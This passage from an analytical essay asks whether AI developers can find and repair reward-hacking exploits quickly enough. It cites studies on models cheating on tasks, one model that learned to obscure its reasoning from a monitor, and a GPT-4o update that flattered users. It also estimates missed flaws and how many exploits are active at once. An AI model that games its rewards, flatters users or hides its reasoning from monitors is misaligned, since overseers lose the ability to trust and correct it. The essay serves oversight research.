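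Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. In a case like Google's, a developer could use these measurements to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the task reward.

Even if every fixed reward eventually fails, developers can keep changing the reward, and they may detect and repair flaws quickly enough. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. There is also some evidence that developers can restore monitoring after training has weakened it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that carried more information about their outputs.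 This made monitoring easier in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor.

A fall in detected cheating is weak support for this reading, because Google's run would also have produced that fall. Developers would need to show that cheating also fell on a measure used neither in training nor in choosing which model to release. They may also lack the right measure when they release a model. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, but the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when the model was released.

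Developers could estimate how many flaws they miss by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find, as a model's best-hidden exploits are likely to be.

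The two readings imply different numbers of active exploits at any time. In a steady state, that number equals the rate at which new exploits appear multiplied by how long each lasts on average. If two appear each month and each lasts half a month, one is active on average. If more capable models find eight a month, developers must cut the average lifetime to about four days to keep the number at one. Exploits that nobody detects last longest, so an average over repaired cases will make the response look faster than it is.

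How quickly developers must repair an exploit depends on the harm it can do before then. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o after a few days of flattery, but it could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice. An agent that breaks into another company's systems may do irreversible damage within hours. The GPT-4o rollback is therefore little evidence that repairs will be quick enough for agents. Stronger evidence would require developers to publish when each exploit began, who found it and whether it returned after the repair.
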